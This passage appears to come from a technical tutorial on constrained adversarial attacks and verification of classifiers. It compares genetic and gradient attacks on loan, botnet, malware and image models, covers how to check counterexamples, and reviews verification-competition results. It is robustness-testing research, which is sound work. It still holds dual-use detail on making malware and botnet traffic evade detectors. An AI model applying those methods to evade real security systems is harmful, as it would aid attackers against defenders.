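| Botnet | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet | PGD, then a solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| Botnet | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After PGD finishes, the solver in the second and sixth rows looks for a nearby input that satisfies the relations. On the botnet data it always found one, but that input never kept the changed label.

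MoEvA2's perfect validity scores mean little, because its population starts with the original row, which is already valid. The last column gives the meaningful comparison, and MoEvA2 has a very large advantage over C-PGD there.

That advantage comes partly from PGD searching poorly even when the relations are ignored. Every successful alteration MoEvA2 found also solves PGD's easier problem, which leaves out the relations. At least 97.48 per cent of the loans could therefore be altered to get a wrong label, yet PGD found such an alteration for only 22.20 per cent. The comparison thus exaggerates what a genetic algorithm gains over a good gradient method.

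Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's failure on the botnet data to the 360 relations, whose penalties have gradients that can oppose one another. C-PGD found nothing on this data after 500, 1,000 or 2,000 iterations. On the loan data, its success rate rose only from 8.88 to 10.75 per cent over the same range.

MoEvA2 depends much more on its budget:

| Data | Generations | Success |
|---|---|---|
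| Loans | 50 | 95.45% |
| Loans | 100 | 97.48% |
| Loans | 200 | 98.45% |
| Botnet | 100 | 12.92% |
| Botnet | 500 | 99.48% |
| Botnet | 1,000 | 100% |

Simonetto and colleagues did a trial run of 100 generations on the botnet data. The predicted probability fell slowly but didn't reach the threshold, so they gave the search more time. An indicator would have stayed constant throughout, and they would have had no reason to continue.

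### A relation that jumps

The same experiments include a defence that adds indicators to the constraints. For a pair of features, Simonetto and colleagues add a new binary feature that is 1 when exactly one of the two is at or above its average. They retrain the network with these extra features and require each one to match its definition. The penalty is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. A mutation that moves one of the original features across its average must also flip the extra feature, or it violates the constraint.

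C-PGD's success rate on the loan data fell from 9.85 per cent to zero. MoEvA2's fell from 97.48 to 80.43 per cent on the loan data and from 100 per cent to zero on the botnet data. Genetic search can evaluate a penalty that jumps, but these results suggest it may still have trouble searching past the jump.

The retrained networks may still have violations despite the drop. MoEvA2's mutation, as described, enforces only conditions on single features, so it can break the new relation. An ordinary repair would fix this by computing each extra feature from the other two after every mutation. Without a test that includes the repair, it is unclear how much of the defence comes from the network and how much from the search being harder.

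Adversarial retraining, which adds successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels, also had mixed results. After the models were retrained on MoEvA2's examples, the attack still succeeded on 85.20 per cent of loans but only 0.8 per cent of botnet records.

### Models without a gradient

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so a small change to the input usually has no effect, but a change that crosses a threshold can make the prediction jump. Genetic search can still be used, but PGD can't, because the gradient is zero wherever it exists.

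Simonetto and colleagues compared MoEvA2 on forests with an extension of an attack by Papernot and colleagues (2016) that ignores relations:

| Data | Attack | Valid | Wrong label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Papernot | 0% | 11.86% | 0% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 99.98% | 61.84% | 41.51% |
| Botnet | Papernot | 79.36% | 13.02% | 0% |
| Botnet | MoEvA2 | 100% | 7.62% | 5.41% |
| Malware | Papernot | 0% | 51.99% | 0% |
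| Malware | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 39.30% |
| Web addresses | Papernot | 84.23% | 11.25% | 8.50% |
| Web addresses | MoEvA2 | 100% | 32.06% | 31.89% |

MoEvA2 did better on every dataset, but on loans and botnet traffic it did much worse than it had against the neural networks. The forests may have fewer violations within the radius. Their flat regions may also slow the search, because many candidates get the same predicted probability, as they would with an indicator. On malware, the attack could always find inputs that got a wrong label, but in most cases it couldn't find one that also satisfied the relations and kept the change small enough.

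### A poor result on images

In Nagisetty and colleagues' comparison on image classifiers, the genetic algorithm had a poor time score (lower is better):

| Tool | Norm ball | Disguised | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGDTest | 18,476 | 143,011 | 45,171 |
| Genetic algorithm | 703,212 | 735,509 | 761,187 |
| Random fuzzer | 734,822 | 780,000 | 780,000 |

If each column covers 650 tasks, the genetic algorithm solved 64 to 127 norm-ball tasks, 38 to 74 disguised tasks, and 16 to 31 flow tasks. It did only somewhat better than random fuzzing, whereas MoEvA2 solved nearly every task on the tabular networks.

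Nagisetty and colleagues don't describe the genetic algorithm's fitness, starting population or other settings, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. If the fitness was the constraint loss given in their paper, the label term was an indicator, and all candidates inside the ball that kept the original label had the same score, which alone could make the algorithm behave almost like the fuzzer.

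The number of features also favours gradients on images. Suppose an image has 784 pixels that all affect the margin equally. A step along the sign of the gradient changes the margin by 784 times the effect of one pixel. A random step of the same size per pixel typically changes it by only about 28 times that effect, in either direction, because most of the pixels' effects cancel out. The number of features can't be the whole explanation, though, because MoEvA2 succeeded on the botnet network, where an attacker can change 432 features, when given 1,000 generations.

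The starting point may matter even more. MoEvA2 starts inside the ball. A random image of 784 pixels has a probability of at most about 10^−312 of being within 0.2 of a given image in every pixel, so a search starting from random images would first have to move into the ball. If the distance term uses the ℓ∞ norm, the fitness improves only when the pixel furthest from its value in the given image moves closer to that value.

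The tasks on images and tables also suit different methods. When a norm ball is the only constraint, a gradient method faces few conflicts between loss terms, and CGDTest is much better at such tasks than C-PGD was at satisfying hundreds of relations. MoEvA2 was therefore compared with a weaker method.

Finally, a genetic algorithm needs many evaluations. A run of 100 generations with 100 children each takes 10,000. To fit Nagisetty and colleagues' 600-second limit, each evaluation would have to take less than 0.06 seconds on a four-core machine, for networks of up to 138 million parameters. By comparison, the loan network that MoEvA2 attacked has fewer than 6,000 parameters.

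A fair comparison would give both methods a margin-based loss, the same starting image and the same computing time. Without such a comparison, we can conclude little about genetic search in general from the score of 703,212.

### Gradient search first

Gradient search is fast and genetic search can succeed where gradients fail, so it makes sense to combine them. Simonetto and colleagues do this in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, with a method of the same name (CAA). CAA first runs CAPGD, the improved version of C-PGD, on every input. It then runs MoEvA2 (written MOEVA in the paper) only on the inputs for which CAPGD found no valid violation. After each stage, the program checks the relations, the label and the distance.

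CAPGD's default budget is much smaller than MoEvA2's. CAPGD takes 10 steps from each of two starting points, while MoEvA2 evaluates 100 children in each of 100 generations.

The tests covered five types of neural network on each of four datasets: web addresses, loans, botnet traffic and the survival of patients in intensive care. The radius was 0.5. The table gives robust accuracy, which is the percentage of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so lower means a stronger attack. An invalid result counts as a failed attack. Running times in seconds are in brackets:

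| Data and network | Before attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses, RLN | 94.4 | 12.6 (1) | 23.6 (74) | 10.8 (19) |
| Web addresses, STG | 93.3 | 72.6 (2) | 58.2 (90) | 58.0 (73) |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 (1) | 0.8 (50) | 0.0 (10) |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 (1) | 24.1 (49) | 2.4 (13) |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 (5) | 10.7 (124) | 7.9 (83) |
| Patients, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 (5) | 13.9 (77) | 5.3 (25) |
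| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 (4) | 40.8 (107) | 40.8 (116) |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 (7) | 0.0 (157) | 0.0 (182) |

CAPGD alone was stronger than MoEvA2 alone in ten of the 20 combinations, weaker in eight and equal in two. Much of genetic search's near-total advantage in the earlier loan experiments therefore came from C-PGD's weaknesses. On the botnet data, however, CAPGD found no violation for any of the five networks, despite its better step sizes and random starts.

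The two methods also succeed on different inputs. In a comparison that included a third attack, only CAPGD found violations for 477 inputs, and only MoEvA2 for 953. CAA runs CAPGD first and then MoEvA2 on the remaining inputs, so it finds more violations than either method does. It is also usually faster than MoEvA2, by up to five times, because MoEvA2 has fewer inputs left to search. On the botnet data it took slightly longer, because CAPGD did not reduce that number.

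Running the genetic stage for more generations can greatly lower the measured robust accuracy. On the botnet data, the RLN network's robust accuracy under CAA was 94.0 per cent with 100 generations, 24.1 with 200 and 0.0 with 1,000. VIME's fell from 40.8 to 6.0 to 0.2 at the same settings. TabTransformer and STG stayed at about 95 per cent even with 1,000 generations.

More generations did not help the search on loans. For TabTransformer, robust accuracy rose from 7.9 per cent with 100 generations to 10.5 per cent with 1,000. Random variation between runs may explain part of the rise. The algorithm may also have lost violations it found earlier, because it returns only its last population.

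### Tabular foundation models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran the same attacks on a newer kind of model. A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on many artificial tables. It classifies a new row without further training, using labelled example rows, called the context, that are included in its input. The attacker can see the model's weights and the context but can change only the row being classified.

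The table gives accuracy on the class that the attacker wants to escape, before the attack, after CAPGD and after CAA:

| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5 |
| RLN | 68.1 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 11.5 / 10.6 | 77.5 / 62.1 / 60.9 |
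| STG | 66.0 / 56.1 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 71.5 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 64.2 / 63.6 |
| Random forest | 64.6 / – / 27.5 | 95.9 / – / 48.3 | 49.3 / – / 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3 | 97.4 / – / 16.3 | 80.4 / – / 35.7 |

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are the foundation models, and XGBoost is another method based on decision trees. Both foundation models are vulnerable, though not always more than older models. RLN does worse on loans and web addresses, and STG does better on all three datasets.

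The genetic stage accounts for the drop from the second figure to the third. On web addresses, that drop is 62.7 percentage points for TabICL and at most 14.6 for the five ordinary neural networks that Djilani and colleagues tested. On the patient data, it is 18.4 points for TabPFNv2, 7.7 for TabICL and at most 2.4 for the ordinary networks. Gradients seem to be a poorer guide for TabPFNv2 and TabICL, but the experiments don't isolate the reason. The botnet data, where gradient search had failed completely, has 756 features, which exceeds these two models' limit of 500, so they weren't tested on it.

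For forests, CAA consists of the genetic stage alone, which misses many violations. Djilani and colleagues also tested the rows CAA produced against one model on the others. On loans, rows produced against the VIME network reduced the forest's accuracy to 6.5 per cent, while attacking the forest directly left it at 27.5 per cent, so the genetic search had missed rows that fool this forest. A tester whose model has no gradient should therefore also attack a neural network trained for the same task and try the resulting rows on the real target.

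Djilani and colleagues then tried to make the foundation models more robust by replacing rows in the context with adversarial versions that keep their correct labels. When they generated these rows with CAPGD, the gradient attack, TabPFNv2's accuracy on web addresses rose from 47.6 to 94.7 per cent under CAPGD, but only from 25.2 to 25.9 per cent under CAA. A tester who ran only CAPGD would have concluded that the defence worked. When they generated the rows with CAA, accuracy under CAA rose to 69.4 per cent.

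## Checking a hit and interpreting a failure

A loss of zero means that the violation formula evaluated to true in the search program, which uses its own copy of the network and its own arithmetic. To check whether a real input breaks the property on the real system, the tester converts the candidate to the system's input format, runs the deployed model on it, and evaluates the original formula on the result, keeping every strict comparison strict.

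The organisers of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers, check violations in much the same way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants had to submit the network's outputs along with each violating input. Some outputs were missing or differed from what the organisers' software computed, so the organisers discarded all the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. A tester should likewise save the input and ignore the score the search printed next to it.

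### Rounding to values the input can take

An image file stores each pixel as one of 256 levels, from 0/255 to 255/255. Suppose x1 and x2 in the running example are pixels and the search returns (0.426, 0.577, 0.5). The logits of A and B are 1.152 and 1.154, so B leads by 0.002. Rounding to the nearest level changes x1 to 109/255 (about 0.4275) and x2 to 147/255 (about 0.5765). A then leads by 0.002, so the rounded input is no longer a hit.

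Rounding moves a feature by at most 1/510, which can change B's lead by up to 0.0078 with two features. If rounding removes the violation, the tester can often restore it by choosing which way to round each feature. Lowering x1 to level 108 and raising x2 to level 148 gives B a lead of 0.014. For a larger input, the sign of the margin's gradient shows which way to round each pixel.

The largest possible shift from rounding grows with the number of pixels. If 784 pixels each change the margin at a rate of 2, rounding could shift it by as much as 3.1. Most of the errors cancel, though, so a typical shift is only about 0.06, and a search that requires a margin of 0.2 would keep nearly all its hits after rounding.

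Rounding can also push a pixel out of the norm ball. If the original pixel is at level 128 and the radius is 0.1, the lower edge of the ball lies halfway between levels 102 and 103, so rounding down to 102 puts the pixel outside. A safer method is to round only to levels inside the ball, here 103 to 153.

The fixed feature x3 has a different problem. Its value of 0.5 lies halfway between levels 127 and 128, so no image file could contain it. Such values appear when a program resizes or rescales an image before the search starts. The region equality then holds for the processed numbers, but the tester still has to find an image file that produces them. Including the preprocessing in the model avoids this, because the search then works on the file's pixels.

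### Tolerances on equalities and bounds

Some equalities can't hold exactly in stored data. The instalment on the example loan of 10,000 is 332.143..., but a bank would record 332.14, so a checker that required exact equality would reject the genuine loan. The tester can keep the check exact by writing the rounding into the formula, so that the instalment must equal the calculated amount rounded to the cent. A region equality needs no tolerance, because the program can copy the original values.

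A general tolerance is riskier because it changes which inputs count as violations. With x3 fixed and a radius of 0.075, B can at best tie with A, so no input satisfies the violation formula. If the checker lets each feature exceed the radius by 0.0001, it accepts (0.4249, 0.5751, 0.5), where B leads by 0.0004.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that in earlier editions, one verifier could prove a property while another returned a counterexample that was valid only under the permitted tolerance, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 the organisers have allowed no tolerance on the input. They run the input through the network on a processor with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes trained networks, and compare the outputs with the specification.

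The organisers do allow small errors in the outputs, since two correct programs can compute slightly different logits. If the outputs miss the condition by no more than 0.0001, the result goes into a separate class. The organisers don't penalise it as wrong, but it can't overturn another tool's proof. A tester can also keep separate lists of confirmed and borderline hits.

### Number precision and ties

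In the running example, two correct programs can disagree on the label. One computes zB by adding 2·x2 and 2·x3, which gives about 2.15, and then subtracting 1. The other first computes 2·x3 − 1, which is exactly zero here, and then adds 2·x2. Single-precision numbers just above 2 are about 0.00000024 apart, twice as far apart as those just above 1, so the first program can lose the last binary digit of 2·x2. The two values of zB can therefore differ by about 0.00000012. If B's lead is no larger than that, the label depends on the order of the additions.

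An attacker can exploit such differences. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that mislead verifiers by detecting the order or precision of floating-point operations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They argue that this happens because bounds on a network's full-precision output don't apply to the output that the deployed program computes.

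The file that a tester exports from the training software may not reveal these details either. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that common exchange formats hide the number types and numerical optimisations of the final system. Tools that verify the program code itself can account for these details but don't scale well to large networks.

For a tester, a hit counts only if the deployed model produces the wrong label, not just the search program's copy of it. A wrong label caused by the deployed model's rounding errors still counts, because users receive it even if exact arithmetic would give the right one. Some systems also vary from run to run, so testers should rerun a borderline hit several times on the same hardware and settings that users have.

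The simplest protection is to continue the search after the first hit. In the running example, continuing to the corner (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) raises B's lead to 0.1, far more than rounding pixels or logits can remove. An exact tie has no lead, so it counts as a borderline hit.

The code that saves a hit can fail too. Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, submitted invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the step that processes them. It finished last of 13 tools, partly for this reason. A checker should therefore read the saved file instead of the copy in the search program's memory.

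### Signs of a faulty search

When a search ends without a hit, a record of each loss term at every step often reveals the fault:

| Sign | Likely cause | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is constant from the first step | An indicator term | The gradient is exactly zero at x0 and at random points nearby, and a hinge on the margin makes it nonzero |
| The loss falls, then sticks at the indicator's weight | A tie | The two largest logits are equal, and doubling the weight doubles the loss |
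| One term falls while another stays where it is | Imbalance | The stuck term starts to fall when its weight is ten times larger |
| The loss is tiny but the formula is false | A product of small factors | Replacing the product with the minimum raises the loss by orders of magnitude |
| The search succeeds only without one constraint | A constraint that the program should enforce directly | With a mask, projection or repair for that constraint, the search succeeds on the full formula |

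Two other faults can produce a constant loss. Rony and colleagues warn that extreme scaling of the logits can hide the gradient. Dividing all the logits by 1,000 leaves the labels unchanged, so if a gradient then appears, the scale caused the constant loss, not an indicator. A loss that stays at zero while the program tries to raise it suggests that the tester is maximising the property's own hinge loss.

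For a tie, the loss depends on the rest of the formula. With a single chosen label, DL2's loss stays at exactly ξ. For "not A" in the running example, DL2 multiplies the indicator by C's gap, so the loss at (0.425, 0.575, 0.5) is 0.65·ξ, which still doubles when ξ doubles.

When the loss terms are imbalanced, raising one term's weight sometimes only makes another term get stuck. The tester can then minimise the stuck term alone from the same starting point. If that term still doesn't reach zero, the weights are not the problem. If it does, an augmented Lagrangian method can adjust the weights during the search.

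If a search succeeds only after a constraint is dropped, either the original search handled the constraint badly or the full formula has no solution. A second search that enforces the constraint by masking helps tell these cases apart. In the running example, a search without x3 = 0.5 finds a hit at radii of 0.1 and 0.06. With x3 masked, the search still succeeds at 0.1, so the handling of the constraint was at fault there. At 0.06 it fails because the full formula has no solution.

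The whole program should also pass a test with a known answer. The tester can enlarge the ball until it contains a correctly classified image of another class, which violates the enlarged property. The loss at that image must be zero, and if it isn't, the formula or its translation contains a mistake, such as a wrong class number. If the loss is zero there but the search from x0 finds nothing in the enlarged ball, the search has missed a known violation and needs to be checked.

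### Why a failed search proves nothing

Even a search without faults visits only a finite number of inputs, and a violation can lie between them. Suppose zC in the running example has a narrow spike at x1 = 0.52, where it rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and falls back, all within 0.001 on either side. Three ordinary neurons are enough to build this. With a radius of 0.06 and x3 fixed, B can't win. C wins at the centre of the spike, because zC is 1.5 there and zA is only 1.34.

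A gradient search from x0 lowers x1 and raises x2, stops at (0.44, 0.56, 0.5) and reports no hit. zC is flat everywhere outside the spike, so its gradient gives the search no direction towards it. A random restart can help only if it lands in the spike, which happens about once in 60 attempts. The chance that 20 restarts all miss it is about 71 per cent.

A verifier works with whole regions instead of single inputs. Without the spike, it can calculate that zA is at least 1.18 throughout the ball, that zB is at most 1.12 and that zC is 0.5. These bounds prove that A wins everywhere in the ball. Calculating such bounds layer by layer is called bound propagation.

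Bounds can also be too loose to settle the question. If the spike reaches only 1.2, C never wins, but the upper limit for zC exceeds the lower limit for zA. The verifier can then split the ball at x1 = 0.5 and bound each half separately. zC stays at 0.5 in the lower half, and zA is at least 1.3 in the upper half, which is enough to prove that C loses in both. This method, called branch and bound, can need an enormous number of splits on a large network, so a verifier may also run out of time.

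There are often many inputs that an attack cannot break and a verifier cannot prove safe. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for five large image classifiers at a radius of 1/255. The smallest classified 51.6 per cent of images correctly. It still classified 37.9 per cent correctly under a PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts, and CROWN, a simple form of bound propagation, proved 20.1 per cent robust. For the 17.8 per cent that withstood the attack but were not proved robust, either the attack missed a violation or the bounds were too loose.

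### Attack success against verified satisfaction

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* shows how misleading a failed attack can be. Its experiments train small networks with constraint losses from several logics, then attack and verify them. The property here is that the true class keeps the largest logit for all inputs within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 of an MNIST image. Marabou, a verifier, had 30 seconds for each case. The figures are percentages of images, averaged over five training runs:

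| Logic used in training | Resisted attack with the same logic's loss | Resisted attack with a Quantitative Linear Logic loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Product | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| STL | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The paper's main results table shows only the first of the two attack columns for these networks. According to the appendix, each attack in that column used a loss from the logic used to train the network. The 94.7 per cent for Gödel therefore reflects a poor attack, not a robust network. When the attack used a Quantitative Linear Logic loss on the same networks, only 0.3 per cent of images resisted.

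Random sampling was just as misleading. On the Gödel networks, 95.3 per cent of random points in the balls satisfied the property, but Marabou found a violation for 99.6 per cent of the images it examined.

The undecided cases matter when comparing the last two rows. Marabou neither proved nor disproved the property for them, so the true share of images that satisfy the property could be anywhere from 10.4 to 36.8 per cent for DL2 and from 46.0 to 76.0 per cent for Quantitative Linear Logic. The stronger attack lowers the upper limits to about 23 and 68 per cent, because an image with a known violation can't satisfy the property. These limits are approximate, since the verifier examined a random subset of the test images. The verified shares also varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 21.6 points for DL2 and 23.2 for Quantitative Linear Logic.

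On this evidence, training with Quantitative Linear Logic produced more robust networks. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* also claims that the gap between resisting an attack and passing verification is consistently smaller for these networks, but that claim depends on the weak attacks. With the same strong attack on every network, the gap is 0.3 points for Gödel, 12.7 for DL2 and 21.8 for Quantitative Linear Logic.

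An attack can also settle cases that a verifier can't finish. On the networks trained with Quantitative Linear Logic, the attack found violations for about 32 per cent of images, while Marabou disproved the property for only 24 per cent within its time limit. Reducing the radius to 0.1 made verification much easier, and Marabou then proved the property in 88.2 per cent of cases and left 0.8 per cent undecided.

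Even the stronger loss misses many violations when the formula is more complicated. In another experiment, networks shown photographs of dice had to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair. On networks trained with Quantitative Linear Logic, an attack using that logic's loss found no violation for 49.7 per cent of images. Marabou verified the property for 14.7 per cent and left 5.9 per cent undecided, so at most 20.6 per cent could satisfy it. The attack therefore missed violations for roughly 29 per cent of images. The test set has only 68 photographs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

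### Attack and proof in the verification competition

In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, a tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

Müller and colleagues confirm that CGDTest came fifth of 11 tools in the 2022 competition. Nagisetty and colleagues give its score as 408.4, compared with 1,274.9 for the winner, the verifier α,β-CROWN. A tool's score on each benchmark depends on the best tool's result there, and its total is the sum over all benchmarks, so it helps to enter many of them, and CGDTest entered every one. FastBATLLNN, which can handle only one kind of network, earned the maximum of 100 on the single benchmark it entered and came ninth.

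The organisers' report suggests that other tools in the competition besides CGDTest were incomplete, meaning that they can't always decide a case. AVeriNN, for example, always overestimates the set of possible outputs, so it can fail to prove a property that holds. Nagisetty and colleagues, however, describe CGDTest as the only incomplete tool.

They also report that CGDTest placed second on the benchmark of large image classifiers mentioned above. This is surprising for a gradient search because the team that proposed the benchmark had removed every image that its PGD attack with 20 restarts could break. CGDTest may have found violations that PGD had missed. But a tool can also earn points by answering that a property holds, and that answer counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the ranking alone doesn't show how many violations CGDTest found.

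SobolBox uses sampling and optimisation to search for a network's extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if none of the outputs it finds violates it. The search can miss a violation, and the tool's developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. Under the 2026 scoring, they raise the tool's score overall only if more than 93.75 per cent of them are correct, assuming that another tool exposes every mistake. SobolBox came last of seven tools in 2025 and twelfth of 13 in 2026.

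Several tools in the 2026 edition first search for a violation and attempt a proof if they find none, or do both at once:

| Tool | Place | Search for a violation | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 5 | A fixed number of simulated inputs | Increasingly exact estimates of the possible outputs |
| n2v | 8 | PGD | Exact or approximate sets of possible outputs |
| SuperSimple | 9 | PGD | CROWN, then a version with optimised bounds |
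| Agate | 13 | A simple attack, in parallel with the proof | Interval bounds, with splitting of the input region |

SuperSimple is the closest to what a tester could build quickly. It never splits a region, and it answers "unknown" if neither PGD nor the bounds settle a case. It still finished ahead of four other tools, on a machine without a GPU. α,β-CROWN, which won again in 2025 and 2026, adds branch and bound to fast bound propagation, so it can settle cases where simple bounds are too loose.

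Verifiers can now handle more of the formulas that a constraint loss can express. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track had a version in VNN-LIB 2.0, which also allows non-linear conditions. PyRAT, which came third, added support that year for VNN-LIB 2.0 queries on several networks. So if a search fails to find a disagreement between two networks, the tester can pass the same formula to a verifier.

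Concrete inputs remain useful even after a proof. ACT, another 2026 entrant, runs sampled inputs through the network and checks whether the outputs lie within its calculated bounds. An output outside those bounds reveals an error in the verifier.
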